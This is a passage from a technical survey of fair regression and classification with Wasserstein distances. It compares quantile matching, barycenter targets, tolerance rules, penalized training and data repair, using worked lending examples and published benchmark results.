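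Quantile matching on random forests had on average 12% more error and 53% less disparity than a method Agarwal, Dudík and Wu published in 2019. The paper presents this as a good trade-off because the second percentage is larger. That argument is weak because a drop in KS from 0.02 to 0.01 on the university data counts as a 50% improvement, even though that drop is no larger than the measurement's standard deviation.

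Chiappa and colleagues ran similar tests with linear models and more groups. Their distance measure divides the squared W2 between each pair of groups by the product of the two groups' standard deviations, then sums the results over all pairs. The division stops a method from appearing fair just because it squeezes all predictions together. One of the rival methods squeezed its predictions this way on the crime data, and its scaled distance stayed at 35.

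| Dataset | Number of groups | Squared error before | After | Scaled distance before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US youth survey | 4 | 1.210 | 1.374 | 4.870 | 0.090 |
| Communities and Crime | 8 | 0.020 | 0.063 | 51.857 | 0.902 |
| Law school | 4 | 0.059 | 0.211 | 3.761 | 0.036 |

Quantile matching removed about 98% or more of the scaled distance in each case. On the youth survey, it had the lowest error of the six fairness methods compared. On the law school data, training with a W2 penalty gave a slightly lower error, 0.202, but left a distance of 0.279, nearly eight times as large as the distance left by quantile matching.

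Matching the distributions raised error by 14% on the youth survey but more than tripled it on the other two datasets. On law school data, the error of the linear model in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* rose only from 0.107 to 0.141. That test had two racial groups, whereas Chiappa and colleagues crossed race with sex, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that nobody should quote a typical increase in error from matching distributions. Both sets of experiments measure error against recorded outcomes, so where the records are biased, part of the increase may come from no longer reproducing the bias.

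### When the score leads to a decision

A lender may care more about how many of its yes-or-no decisions are right than about squared error. Gaucher, Schreuder and Chzhen (2023), in *Fair learning with Wasserstein barycenters for non-decomposable performance measures*, show that the W2 barycenter is still the right target in this case, even though W1 is the distance that counts decisions. If the groups' scores have continuous distributions without gaps, the most accurate decisions under demographic parity come from solving the fair regression problem and approving everyone whose new score is at least 1/2.

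Here is why. Under parity, the lender approves the same share of each group, and it does best to take the top scorers. Suppose it is considering whether to go one step further down the ranking in every group at once, to rank $v$. Approving the people there is right with probability $Q_a(v)$ in group $a$ and wrong otherwise. Over the whole population, the step gains accuracy when

$$\sum_a p_a Q_a(v) > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

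The left-hand side is the W2 barycenter's score at rank $v$. The average appears because parity forces the lender to lower its score cutoffs in all groups together, so gains in one group have to offset losses in another.

The W1 barycenter can give worse decisions. Suppose 60% of applicants belong to a group where everyone has an accurate score of 0.55, and the other 40% belong to a group where everyone has an accurate score of 0.3.

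| Rule | Decisions | Decisions changed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | Approve the first group only | 0% | 61% |
| W1 barycenter (all scores 0.55) | Approve everyone | 40% | 45% |
| W2 barycenter (all scores 0.45) | Refuse everyone | 60% | 55% |

The W1 barycenter preserves more of the original decisions but leads to more mistakes. If the groups were the same size, references at 0.3 and 0.55 would both be W1 barycenters, even though the first would lead to refusing everyone and the second to approving everyone. Gaucher and colleagues mention this lack of uniqueness as a drawback of W1.

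They also derive the exact loss of accuracy, which is the average distance of the original scores from 1/2 minus the average distance of the new scores from 1/2. In the example these averages are 0.11 and 0.05, so the loss is 0.06, which agrees with the table. For the lender with groups A and B, both averages are 0.2 and the loss is zero, as it should be for a lender that already satisfies parity at 0.5.

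The loss is never more than the average distance that scores move, which is the weighted distance to the reference, here the W2 barycenter. If the scores are accurate probabilities, the criterion is therefore also an upper limit on the accuracy lost by enforcing parity. The limit can be far above the true loss, as it is for the lender, where the limit is 0.056 and the loss is zero.

The most accurate decisions under ordinary demographic parity come from scores that also satisfy strong demographic parity. A lender that requires parity at every threshold therefore loses no further accuracy at a threshold of 1/2. The same scores also serve other goals with a different threshold. One such goal is to maximize the F1 score, which is twice the number of correct approvals divided by the number of approvals plus the number of people who would repay. Under parity, the lender does this with a threshold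 of about 0.38 on the new scores, which approves three quarters of each group.

Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022), in *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*, reach the minimum error by another route, which does use W1. They treat the decisions themselves as the reference, so that it contains only the values 0 and 1. Moving a score of 0.7 up to 1 costs 0.3, which is the probability that approving the person is a mistake. Moving it down to 0 costs 0.7, the probability that refusing is a mistake. With two possible decisions, the lowest error rate under parity is therefore

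$$\min_{r} \sum_a p_a \, W_1(P_a, B_r)$$

where $B_r$ is a distribution with a share $r$ at 1 and the rest at 0. This is the weighted distance to the reference again, with a restriction on what the reference may be. For the lender it gives the following error rates.

| Share approved in each group | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 56.25% | 38.75% | 30% | 31.25% | 43.75% |

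The best choice is to approve half of each group. Thresholding the W2 barycenter's scores at 1/2 gives the same answer, since 0.675 and 0.85 are above 1/2 while 0.25 and 0.475 are below it. Neither result supports thresholding the ordinary W1 barycenter, which may take any score between 0 and 1.

Xian and colleagues prove their result for any number of groups and possible decisions. They allow randomized decisions, so ties cause no difficulty. When outcomes are perfectly predictable, the formula depends only on base rates. With two equally large groups and base rates of 60% and 40%, even a perfect predictor must be wrong in at least 10% of cases to satisfy parity.

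Choosing a distance to measure disparity is thus separate from choosing a target for the scores. The W1 barycenter is a suitable target for an institution that has to justify every departure from its existing decisions. The W2 barycenter is better for an institution that trusts its scores as probabilities and wants the fewest mistakes.

### Other losses and several outputs

*Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem from squared error to a wide class of loss functions. Its main condition is that raising a prediction reduces expected loss more for people with higher expected outcomes. The best fair predictor then has the form $Q(F_a(f(x,a)))$, so quantile matching remains optimal and only the reference depends on the loss. At each rank, the best reference score is the single number that minimizes expected loss over people at that rank across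 all groups, with each group weighted by its population share.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, leads to the weighted average of the groups' scores at each rank, just as squared error does. This strengthens the case for the W2 barycenter when scores are probabilities. Absolute error leads to the median of the possible outcomes at that rank, which can differ from the median of the groups' predictions. If outcomes were perfectly predictable, the two medians would be the same and the W1 barycenter would be optimal. Suppose that at some rank the predicted salaries are 50,000 in a group with 75% of the population and 40,000 in the other. Under absolute error, the best common prediction is 50,000 if there is no noise. If the noise is smooth, symmetric and large compared with the gap, the best prediction is close to the weighted average, 47,500. So the exact W1 barycenter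 is rarely the best choice, even under absolute error.

For many losses the best reference has no formula, so Feng and colleagues estimate it in two steps. They fit a separate model for each group and convert its predictions to within-group ranks. Then they pool all groups and fit one increasing function from rank to outcome, using whichever loss they want to minimize. Any such function gives the groups the same distribution of predictions, so the second step needs no fairness constraint. It needs outcome data, unlike the method with split samples. On the crime data, they predicted the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the crime rate. Their method had a lower loss than an earlier one that fits an ordinary model and then finds the closest fair predictor in squared distance.

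Some models produce several scores for each person, and matching each score separately across groups may not be enough. Li, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Output Distributional Fairness via Post-Processing*, give the example of a college that predicts whether applicants will accept an offer and whether they will complete the degree. Each score can have the same distribution in both groups even when the combinations of scores differ. If high scores on the two predictions tend to go together in only one group, a college that requires both may admit students from that group alone.

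Li and colleagues prove that the squared-error theorem still holds when each person has several scores, with the W2 barycenter of the groups' joint distributions as the target. But people with several scores have no single rank, so quantile matching no longer works, and they have to compute the optimal transport plan numerically. Li and colleagues use an approximate barycenter to keep the computation manageable and score new applicants by averaging over similar people in the sample.

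## Allowing a limited gap in exchange for accuracy

Quantile matching removes the whole distance between groups. Under squared error, the error added by moving a score grows with the square of the move, so moving scores halfway adds a quarter as much error as moving them all the way. An institution may also doubt that zero is the right target. If the lender's scores are calibrated, repayment rates differ by 0.15 between its groups. Someone who believes that half of that difference is real could accept a distance of 0.075, an approach similar to Yeom and Tschantz's proposal.

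The allowance can be an absolute tolerance, such as a W1 distance of at most 0.05, or a fraction of the model's original unfairness. Chzhen and Schreuder prefer the fraction because they find an absolute tolerance unintuitive. But an absolute tolerance is fairly easy to interpret for W1 between scores from 0 to 1, where 0.05 means an average gap in approval rates of 5 percentage points across thresholds. A fraction also favours whoever starts with the larger gap. If two lenders both halve their disparity, the one that began with twice as much still has twice as much. The drawback of an absolute tolerance is that the same number may require no change to one model and a large change to another.

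### Moving part of the way

Chiappa and colleagues show that each group should move along a shortest path from its original distribution to the barycenter. If a group starts at distance $d$ from the barycenter and must end within distance $r$ of it, the triangle inequality implies that it must move at least $d - r$. It moves exactly that far if it follows a shortest path and stops at distance $r$.

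The shortest path under W2 moves every score the same fraction of the way to its fully matched value. Halfway along, the lender's group A has scores of 0.275, 0.4875, 0.6875 and 0.875, and group B has scores of 0.175, 0.4375, 0.6375 and 0.775. The W1 distance between the groups drops from 0.15 to 0.075. Squared error rises by about 0.0012, compared with 0.0047 for full matching.

Under W1, there are many shortest paths from a group's score distribution to the barycenter. One of them blends the distribution functions, so the halfway point is an equal mixture of the two distributions. This path is not a shortest one under W2. If a group's scores are all 0 and the barycenter is at 1, the equal mixture is a W2 distance of 0.71 from each, and these distances add up to 1.41, while the direct distance is 1. Chiappa and colleagues present their algorithm as one for Wasserstein distances in general,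 but because it blends distribution functions, it follows a shortest path for W1, not W2.

Whether removing only part of the disparity saves a more than proportional amount of change also depends on how the institution measures change. If it counts changed decisions, the saving is only proportional. Scores must move by at least $D - D'$ on average to reduce the weighted distance to the W1 barycenter from $D$ to $D'$, so halving the disparity takes half as many changed decisions as removing it. For the lender, that means changing 1.875% of decisions instead of 3.75%.

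### A fraction of the original unfairness

Chzhen and Schreuder measure unfairness, $U$, as the weighted sum of squared W2 distances from the groups to their W2 barycenter. Let $f$ be the best possible predictor and $f_0$ its fully matched version. They look for the most accurate predictor whose unfairness is at most $\alpha\, U(f)$, and find that it mixes the two:

$$f_\alpha = \sqrt{\alpha}\, f + (1-\sqrt{\alpha})\, f_0$$

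Its added risk, meaning the increase in squared error over $f$, is

$$\mathbb{E}(f - f_\alpha)^2 = (1-\sqrt{\alpha})^2\, U(f)$$

where $U(f)$ is the full cost of matching the groups exactly.

The square root appears because $U$ is a squared distance. The mixture leaves each group at $\sqrt{\alpha}$ times its original distance from the barycenter, which becomes $\alpha$ after squaring. To see that nothing does better, take any other predictor $g$ and write $R(g)$ for its added risk. Going from the original distributions to a common one by way of $g$'s distributions cannot be shorter than going directly, so

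$$\sqrt{U(f)} \le \sqrt{R(g)} + \sqrt{U(g)}$$

If $U(g)$ is at most $\alpha\, U(f)$, then $R(g)$ is at least $(1-\sqrt{\alpha})^2\, U(f)$, which is the risk of the mixture.

| Unfairness left ($\alpha$) | Distance left ($\sqrt{\alpha}$) | Share of the full cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 75% | 87% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 71% | 8.6% |
| 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 10% | 32% | 47% |
| 1% | 10% | 81% |
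| 0% | 0% | 100% |

Halving unfairness takes only 8.6% of the accuracy loss required to eliminate it, partly because unfairness is measured here as a squared distance. Half the squared distance is still 71% of the distance, so the lender's W1 would fall only from 0.15 to 0.106, and its approval rates would still differ by more than 10 percentage points on average. Halving the distance itself takes 25% of the full accuracy loss, which is still a good tradeoff and the fairer figure to quote.

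Like full matching, the mixtures preserve the order within each group and, with population weights, the overall average score. Together they form the whole Pareto frontier, the set of predictors that cannot be made more accurate without becoming less fair, or fairer without becoming less accurate. The frontier shows the trade-off at each value of $\alpha$, but the institution has to choose the value.

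Chzhen and Schreuder prove that any method that reliably meets the fairness limit has a risk of at least $(1-\sqrt{\alpha})^2\, U(f)$, and also at least the ordinary estimation error for the problem. More data reduces the estimation error but not the loss in accuracy due to the fairness limit.

The frontier can be hard to estimate when there are many features and few labelled examples. Wegel, Kovačević and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *Learning Pareto manifolds in high dimensions*, using the same unfairness measure in a linear model with two groups. The usual remedy for scarce data is a penalty that favours models with few features. The most accurate model may need only a few, but a partly fair one may need many more to offset every feature on which the groups differ. Wegel and colleagues therefore estimate the underlying quantities first, using the penalty where it is justified,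 and then work out the trade-off.

### Three rules for an absolute tolerance

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues solved the problem with an absolute tolerance for two groups under squared error. Let $\Delta(v)$ be the original gap between the groups' scores at rank $v$, and $\Delta'(v)$ the gap after adjustment. Let $\bar Q(v)$ be the weighted average of the two scores at that rank, which is also the W2 barycenter's score, and $\bar Q'(v)$ the same average after adjustment. If the groups have shares $p$ and $1-p$, the added risk is

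$$\int_0^1 (\bar Q - \bar Q')^2\, dv + p(1-p)\int_0^1 (\Delta - \Delta')^2\, dv$$

The tolerance restricts only the gap, so changing the average would add risk for no benefit. The best solution keeps $\bar Q' = \bar Q$ and uses the permitted gap $\Delta'$ closest to the original. The new scores are $\bar Q + (1-p)\Delta'$ in the first group and $\bar Q - p\Delta'$ in the second.

The permitted gap closest to the original depends on which distance is limited. A limit on W1 subtracts the same amount from the gap at every rank, stopping at zero. A limit on W2 multiplies every gap by the same factor. A limit on W-infinity, the largest gap at any rank, caps every gap at the tolerance and leaves smaller gaps unchanged. Here is what each limit does to the lender's gaps of 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 with a tolerance of 0.05.

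| Distance limited | Gaps left, lowest to highest rank | W1 left | Share of the full cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | 0.1, 0, 0, 0.1 | 0.05 | 40% |
| W2 | 0.063, 0.032, 0.032, 0.063 | 0.047 | 47% |
| W-infinity | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05 | 50% |

Under the W1 limit, the scores change as follows.

| Quarter of the group | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.3 | 0.275 | 0.1 | 0.175 |
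| Second | 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.4 | 0.475 |
| Third | 0.7 | 0.675 | 0.6 | 0.675 |
| Highest | 0.9 | 0.875 | 0.7 | 0.775 |

Everyone in A loses 0.025 and everyone in B gains 0.075. The middle ranks now match exactly, and the remaining gap is at the bottom and top, where it was largest. This happens because removing 0.01 from a gap lowers W1 by the same amount at any rank, while each further 0.01 removed at the same rank adds more squared error than the one before. The plan that adds the least squared error therefore removes the same amount at every rank, and small gaps close first.

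For a selective lender, this can defeat the purpose. At a threshold of 0.8, the lender approves a quarter of A and nobody in B, both before and after the W1 adjustment. The other two rules lift B's top score just above 0.8, which equalizes approval rates at that threshold. Neither guarantees equal rates at other thresholds. At 0.85, the lender rejects even B's top applicants under all three rules. An institution that selects only from the top should check where in the score range the remaining gap lies before it accepts a W1 tolerance.

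### More than two groups

With three or more groups, every pair has to meet the tolerance, and Wang and colleagues generally have to optimize numerically. A simpler approach is to keep every group within half the tolerance of the barycenter, since every pair then meets the tolerance by the triangle inequality.

The shortcut loses more accuracy than a direct limit on the W1 distance between the groups because it limits each group separately. For the lender's tolerance of 0.05, it requires both groups to be within 0.025 of the W2 barycenter. Group A starts much closer to the barycenter than group B, so the direct limit could let B stay farther away if A moved closer. The shortcut incurs 44% of the accuracy loss that closing the gap completely would cause, compared with 40% for the direct limit.

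Wang and colleagues also ran a simulation with three groups making up 20%, 30% and 50% of the population. With the tolerance set to half the original largest gap, the smallest group's scores moved almost three times as far as the largest group's. The middle group was already close enough to both others, so only the gap between the lowest- and highest-scoring groups reached the limit. Squared error on new data was 3.67 with no gap allowed, 1.78 with half the original gap allowed and 1.14 with all of it allowed. Allowing half the gap recovered about 75% of the lost accuracy, in line with the theory for squared error.

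The paper's simulation of yes-or-no decisions showed a smaller benefit from allowing a limited gap. Reducing the largest gap between the groups' scores by 35% lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 74.6%, while aiming for exact parity reduced the gap by 83% and lowered accuracy to 70.2%. The partial correction therefore achieved 42% of the gap reduction with 32% of the accuracy loss. These results come from a single simulated dataset, so the exact ratio means little.

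### Income predictions in California

Wang and colleagues tested the tolerance on 2018 census data for 207,019 Californian adults. Their model predicted the logarithm of income from nine features, including education, occupation and working hours. The model did not use race, which only defined the groups, but the adjustment still requires knowing each person's group. They trained the model on 40% of the records, learned the adjustment on 30% and tested it on the rest.

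The first comparison was between white and non-white adults, whose predictions were separated by a W1 distance of 0.187 before adjustment. The predictions are on a logarithmic scale, so this is a difference of roughly 20% in predicted income at the same rank. The model's $R^2$, the share of the variation in outcomes that it explained, was 0.5817. Aiming for exact parity removed more than 90% of the distance and lowered $R^2$ by only 0.0078.

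With the tolerance at about half the original distance, the W1 rule recovered 61.6% of the lost $R^2$ and the W2 rule 61.4%, so the choice of distance hardly mattered here. The theory predicts a recovery of about 73% for the W2 rule, and part of the shortfall comes from the procedure. Any active adjustment uses estimated ranks to replace scores, which loses a little accuracy, while the unadjusted model skips that step. $R^2$ jumps by 0.0008 between the loosest active tolerance and no adjustment. If skipping the step caused that whole jump, correcting for it would bring the recovery closer to 69%.

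The second comparison used data on 172,850 white, Black and Asian adults. White adults made up about three quarters of the sample used to learn the adjustment, but at every tolerance the largest gap was between Black and Asian adults. An auditor who compared each group only with the majority would have missed it. Aiming for exact parity reduced the largest W2 gap from 0.279 to 0.082 and lowered $R^2$ by 0.0099. The remaining gap shows that a tolerance met on one sample may not hold on the next, even when each sample has over 50,000 people.

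These losses in accuracy are tiny compared with those on the crime and law-school data, where full matching multiplied the error. The study used one random split, no survey weights and arbitrary numerical codes for categories such as occupation, so it is better evidence for the shape of the trade-off than for its size.

### Parity only where decisions happen

A tolerance allows a small gap anywhere on the scale, but a constraint can instead rule out gaps at a few chosen points and allow any gap elsewhere. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* takes the second approach because rules and audits often concern only a few points. EU and UK pay-reporting rules require medians and quartiles, and US lending audits compare approval rates.

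In one version, the institution fixes both the thresholds and the share of each group that must fall below each one. In another, each group must match the population's share at each threshold. Fixing the shares, like choosing a reference, affects how the adjustment is divided between groups. If the thresholds are group A's quartiles, for example, A already complies and only B's scores must be adjusted.

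The approach can require little or no change to scores. The lender already has parity at 0.5, so a list containing only that threshold requires no change and leaves W1 at 0.15. Adding 0.8 to the list requires raising the scores of B's top quarter from 0.7 to just above 0.8, which is 13% of the full adjustment. But if the lender later raises its threshold to 0.82, it will again approve a quarter of A and nobody in B. The paper warns that badly chosen thresholds can hide disparities elsewhere and allow superficial compliance. It recommends publishing the chosen thresholds and testing alternatives.

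*Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* requires parity at every threshold above a cutoff, so that parity still holds if the threshold is later raised. The institution can also fix the share of each group that must score above the cutoff. People ranked high enough to be in that share receive the W2 barycenter's score for their rank, or a score just above the cutoff if that is higher. Everyone else keeps their own score, capped at the cutoff.

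If the lender sets the cutoff at 0.6 and wants half of each group above it, the top half of each group gets the same scores, 0.675 and 0.85, and the bottom half keeps its old scores. This causes half the accuracy loss of a full adjustment and leaves W1 at 0.075. The result is worse by the W1 criterion than the earlier W1 adjustment, which left a gap of 0.05 with 40% of the full accuracy loss. But it is better for a lender that never sets its threshold below 0.6, because the groups' approval rates are equal at every threshold it might use.

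The cutoff can distort nearby scores. In the paper's simulation, one group's scores piled up just above the cutoff, while the other group had no scores just below it. People in the pile have had their scores raised to fill their group's share, and a slightly higher threshold would exclude many of them at once. When no policy fixes the share, the method can choose the share that adds the least squared error. In tests on law-school grades, crime rates and California house prices, lowering the cutoff moved the results gradually from those of the unadjusted model to those of full matching.

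## Training with a Wasserstein penalty and repairing the data

Quantile matching adjusts an existing model's scores, and the institution must know each applicant's group to apply it. Institutions can also penalize the distance between groups during training, which can produce a model that doesn't need group labels once it is in use. Or they can repair the data before training, which can serve several models, including ones not yet built.

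### The penalized loss

Jiang and colleagues added a penalty to logistic regression, which computes a score as

$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta \cdot w}}$$

Here $w$ lists a person's features, their group labels and the constant 1, and $\theta$ holds the coefficients the model learns. Ordinary training minimizes the cross-entropy $L(\theta)$, which is low when people with a positive outcome score near 1 and everyone else scores near 0. The penalized version minimizes

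$$\alpha L(\theta) + (1-\alpha)\,\beta \sum_a W_1(P_a, R)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the penalty and $R$ is the W1 barycenter.

The barycenter uses population weights, but the sum counts every group equally. Moving one of the lender's four B applicants by 0.1 can change the sum by 0.025, while the same move for one of the twelve A applicants can change it by only 0.008. Both moves would count the same in the weighted distance to the reference. The penalty therefore protects small groups better than the criterion does, but it is also more sensitive to noise in their scores.

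### The gradient

Gradient descent needs to know how the penalty changes when the coefficients change slightly. A small change in scores usually leaves the same transport plan cheapest, so Jiang and colleagues hold the plan fixed and differentiate only the distances. If a group's $n$ scores $s_i$ and the reference's $n$ points $r_i$ are both sorted, then

$$W_1 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |s_i - r_i|, \qquad \nabla_\theta W_1 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \operatorname{sign}(s_i - r_i)\; s_i(1-s_i)\; w_i$$

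The sign gives which way a score should move, and $s_i(1-s_i)$ is the slope of the logistic curve at that score. When the sample sizes differ, one score may be split between neighbouring reference points, but the calculation is otherwise the same.

For the lender, the barycenter is group A's distribution, and every B score is below its target. The gradient for group B's coefficient is minus the average of 0.09, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.21, or −0.195. Raising that coefficient by 0.1 would reduce B's distance by about 0.02.

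Changing this coefficient alone cannot close the gap, because it shifts all of B's scores by the same amount on the logistic scale. The best such shift reduces the distance from 0.15 to about 0.07. To reduce it further, the model must change how it uses the other features, which also affects group A. Quantile matching avoids this problem because it can move each score separately.

### The training loop

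Training starts from an ordinary logistic regression and has four steps.

1. Compute the barycenter of the groups' score distributions.
2. Sort each group's scores and match them to the barycenter.
3. Change the coefficients slightly in the direction that reduces the penalized loss.
4. Recompute the scores and repeat from step 2, returning to step 1 at chosen intervals.

In the experiments, Jiang and colleagues trained for up to 80,000 steps, which was shorter than the interval for returning to step 1. They therefore computed the barycenter only once, from the original model's scores.

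A fixed reference prevents a model from reducing the penalty to zero by giving everyone the same score, which it could do if the algorithm updated the barycenter at every step. With A's distribution as the fixed reference, for example, giving everyone 0.6 leaves each of the lender's groups at a distance of 0.2. But a fixed reference stops being the barycenter once the scores change, so two groups can have identical score distributions and still incur a penalty.

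### Leaving out group labels

In the group-blind variant, Jiang and colleagues remove the group labels from $w$. Training still requires the labels, because the penalty compares groups, but the finished model does not.

Two people with the same features now get the same score, so training can narrow the gap only by changing how much weight the model gives each feature. Suppose group A's applicants tend to have longer credit histories than group B's. Giving less weight to credit history brings the groups' score distributions closer, but it also lowers the scores of B applicants with long histories.

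### Results on four datasets

On the Adult income data, Jiang and colleagues compared four groups defined by race and sex. One baseline adds a constant to each group's scores. Two others train a linear model while requiring each group's positive rate to be close to the population's, one at a single threshold and the other at 21.

| Method | Error at 0.5 | Error averaged over thresholds | Pairwise disparity |
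|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.142 | 0.198 | 0.806 |
| Constant added to each group | 0.165 | 0.289 | 1.058 |
| Equal rates at one threshold | 0.205 | 0.198 | 0.166 |
| Equal rates at 21 thresholds | 0.219 | 0.207 | 0.203 |
| W1 penalty | 0.199 | 0.208 | 0.044 |
| W1 penalty, group-blind | 0.230 | 0.233 | 0.023 |
| Quantile matching | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.042 |

Four groups make six pairs, so a pairwise disparity of 0.806 is an average gap of about 13 percentage points per pair. The penalty reduced the average gap to less than one point, while the error averaged over thresholds rose only from 0.198 to 0.208.

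The penalty does less well on error at the 0.5 threshold, which rose from 0.142 to 0.199. Quantile matching reached about the same disparity with an error of 0.174. About a quarter of the people in Adult have high incomes, so predicting a low income for everyone would give an error of about 0.25. The group-blind model's error of 0.230 is only slightly lower.

Jiang and colleagues prefer the averaged error because it doesn't depend on one threshold, but it is a poor measure of accuracy. If the threshold is drawn uniformly from $[0,1]$, a person with score $s$ gets the wrong decision with probability $1-s$ if their outcome is positive and $s$ if it is negative. The averaged error is therefore the mean distance between score and outcome, which rewards extreme scores. For people with a 30% chance of a positive outcome, the accurate score of 0.3 gives an averaged error of 0.42, while a score of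 0 gives 0.30.

On the other three datasets, the penalty removed most of the disparity at a high price.

| Dataset | Groups | Error at 0.5: no constraint | Penalty | Group-blind | Disparity: no constraint | Penalty | Group-blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 2 | 0.248 | 0.306 | 0.306 | 0.103 | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| Bank Marketing | 5 | 0.094 | 0.114 | 0.114 | 0.610 | 0.050 | 0.018 |
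| Communities and Crime | 8 | 0.116 | 0.313 | 0.313 | 7.649 | 0.039 | 0.051 |

These errors suggest that the penalized models give almost everyone the same decision at 0.5. The crime task is to identify communities above the 70th percentile of crime, so labelling every community low-crime would be wrong about 30% of the time. For the other two datasets, the usual figures are 30% bad credit risks and 11% subscribers, which also roughly match the errors. The disparity at 0.5 also supports this explanation: it is 0.001 on the bank data and zero on the other two. On German Credit, the model with equal rates at 21 thresholds also has an error of exactly 0.306 and no disparity, which is what would happen if all three methods approved everyone.

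This may be because Jiang and colleagues picked the settings with the lowest pairwise disparity, and one of the values they tried was $\alpha = 0$, which removes the accuracy term from the loss. They also note that stopping training early gives intermediate trade-offs. The tables therefore show how far the penalty can reduce disparity, and a weaker penalty might have kept more of the model's accuracy.

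Jiang and colleagues tested the pooled distribution as a target only for quantile matching. It left somewhat more disparity than the barycenter, but its error at a threshold of 0.5 was lower on three of the four datasets and equal on the fourth. An institution that uses that threshold might reasonably prefer the pooled target, which is also simpler to compute.

### Penalties for boosted trees

Many institutions use gradient-boosted trees instead of logistic regression for tabular data. Boosting adds small decision trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. The algorithm builds each tree from the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to each person's current score.

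Shilova, Sakho and colleagues (2026), in *OT-FairBoost*, add a penalty to this process. They use the squared W2 distance between two groups, with no shared reference. For a person with score $z$ in a group of $n$, let $T(z)$ be the other group's score at the same rank. The derivatives of the penalty are

$$\frac{2}{n}\big(z - T(z)\big) \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{2}{n}$$

B's lowest applicant scores 0.2 below the A applicant at the same rank, and B's second-lowest scores 0.1 below. The W2 penalty pushes the lowest applicant twice as hard as the second-lowest, while a W1 penalty would push both equally. W1 also has a second derivative of zero wherever it is smooth, which makes it awkward for boosting.

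Trees create another difficulty because everyone in the same leaf gets the same score, and when scores are tied, the derivative depends on whether a person's score moves up or down. Shilova and colleagues use the upward derivative and show that the difference between the two derivatives disappears in large samples.

One test of the method predicted income for 34,003 people in Tennessee. Another used the Communities and Crime data, this time to predict the crime rate itself. The table compares the method with quantile matching to the W2 barycenter. Precision-recall area measures how well a model ranks people, and higher values are better.

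| Test | Measure | No constraint | W2 penalty | Quantile matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | Precision-recall area (%) | 77.3 | 75.6 | 74.3 |
| | Gap in positive rates (points) | 18.5 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| Income, by ethnicity | Precision-recall area (%) | 76.9 | 76.3 | 74.6 |
| | Largest gap in positive rates (points) | 20.2 | 4.2 | 7.8 |
| Crime rate | Mean absolute error | 9.0 | 13.3 | 14.0 |
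| | Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance (%) | 67.0 | 9.7 | 5.9 |

The penalty clearly did better than quantile matching in the test with several ethnic groups. In the other two tests it was slightly more accurate and slightly less fair, and the accuracy differences were about as large as the variation between test folds. Its main advantage is that the finished model does not need group labels. For the income tests, the gaps are between the groups' yes-or-no decisions, so they don't show how closely the full score distributions match.

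Another test used more than a million job advertisement records to predict who would interact with an ad. The penalty raised the ratio between the groups' positive rates from 0.81 to 0.94 but barely changed the absolute gap, which fell from 1.35 to 1.30 percentage points. These figures imply that the higher of the two positive rates rose from about 7% to about 23%. The ratio improved mainly because the model made positive predictions for far more people in both groups.

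### Correcting a trained model

Retraining a large model for every level of fairness is expensive. Franks and Miroshnikov instead keep the trained model $f$ and subtract a correction:

$$f_\theta(x) = f(x) - \sum_j \theta_j w_j(x)$$

The functions $w_j$ are fixed in advance, and only the coefficients $\theta_j$ are learned. Each $w_j$ can be a simple function of a single feature, a combination of the model's own trees, or a Shapley value, which measures how much a feature contributes to a person's score. None of them uses group membership.

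The tree model's score jumps as a person's features change, but the corrected score changes smoothly with $\theta$, so gradient descent works. Positive rates still jump when a score crosses a threshold, so Franks and Miroshnikov replace the jump with a steep curve. In their experiments, they penalized the squared gap in positive rates, averaged over thresholds, and also plotted the results against W1.

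The corrected model is also easy to explain, which matters because US lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. With many standard explanation methods, a sum of functions can be explained by adding the explanations of its terms. A lender can therefore explain the original model and the correction functions once, then combine those explanations for any choice of $\theta$.

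Franks and Miroshnikov compared these corrections with a group-blind form of quantile matching. This method computes the matched scores using group labels, then trains a second model to predict them from features alone. For example, with the W2 barycenter as the target, an original score of 0.7 becomes 0.675 for a member of A and 0.85 for a member of B. If 40% of people with an applicant's features belong to B, the second model should predict $0.6 \times 0.675 + 0.4 \times 0.85 = 0.745$ for an applicant whose original score is 0.7. The second model doesn't need group labels, but because it averages over the groups, their score distributions no longer match exactly.

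No method was best on every dataset. On Adult, group-blind quantile matching and corrections to the trees gave the best trade-offs. On Bank Marketing, where only 2,261 of 41,188 people belonged to the protected age group, correcting the trees did worst because it overfitted to the outcomes. Training the correction to stay close to the original model's scores instead of the recorded outcomes made it perform nearly as well as group-blind quantile matching. On COMPAS, which has only five features, all the methods performed similarly.

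### What repaired data guarantees

Data repair changes the features before training so that their distribution is the same in every group. Feldman and colleagues repaired one feature at a time, which can leave the relationships between features different across groups. The same can happen when an institution matches several scores separately.

Del Barrio and colleagues move the joint distribution of each group's features to a barycenter. If the repaired features have the same joint distribution in every group, any model that uses only those features, without group labels or unrepaired features, satisfies strong demographic parity, whatever it predicts. The institution must also repair new applicants' data in the same way, which usually requires knowing their group.

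When the match is only approximate, the guarantee depends on the model. Suppose the score changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance between two people's features $X$. Then

$$W_1(P_A, P_B) \le L \; W_1(X_A, X_B)$$

The pairing argument from *Fairness Through Awareness* applies here too if two people's scores can differ by at most $L$ times the distance between their features. A decision tree has no such $L$, because its score can jump after a tiny change in a feature, so even a small difference left by the repair can produce a large gap in scores. Shilova and colleagues warn, citing earlier work, that repair methods do not generally guarantee fairness for every model trained on the repaired data.

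### Repairing many features at once

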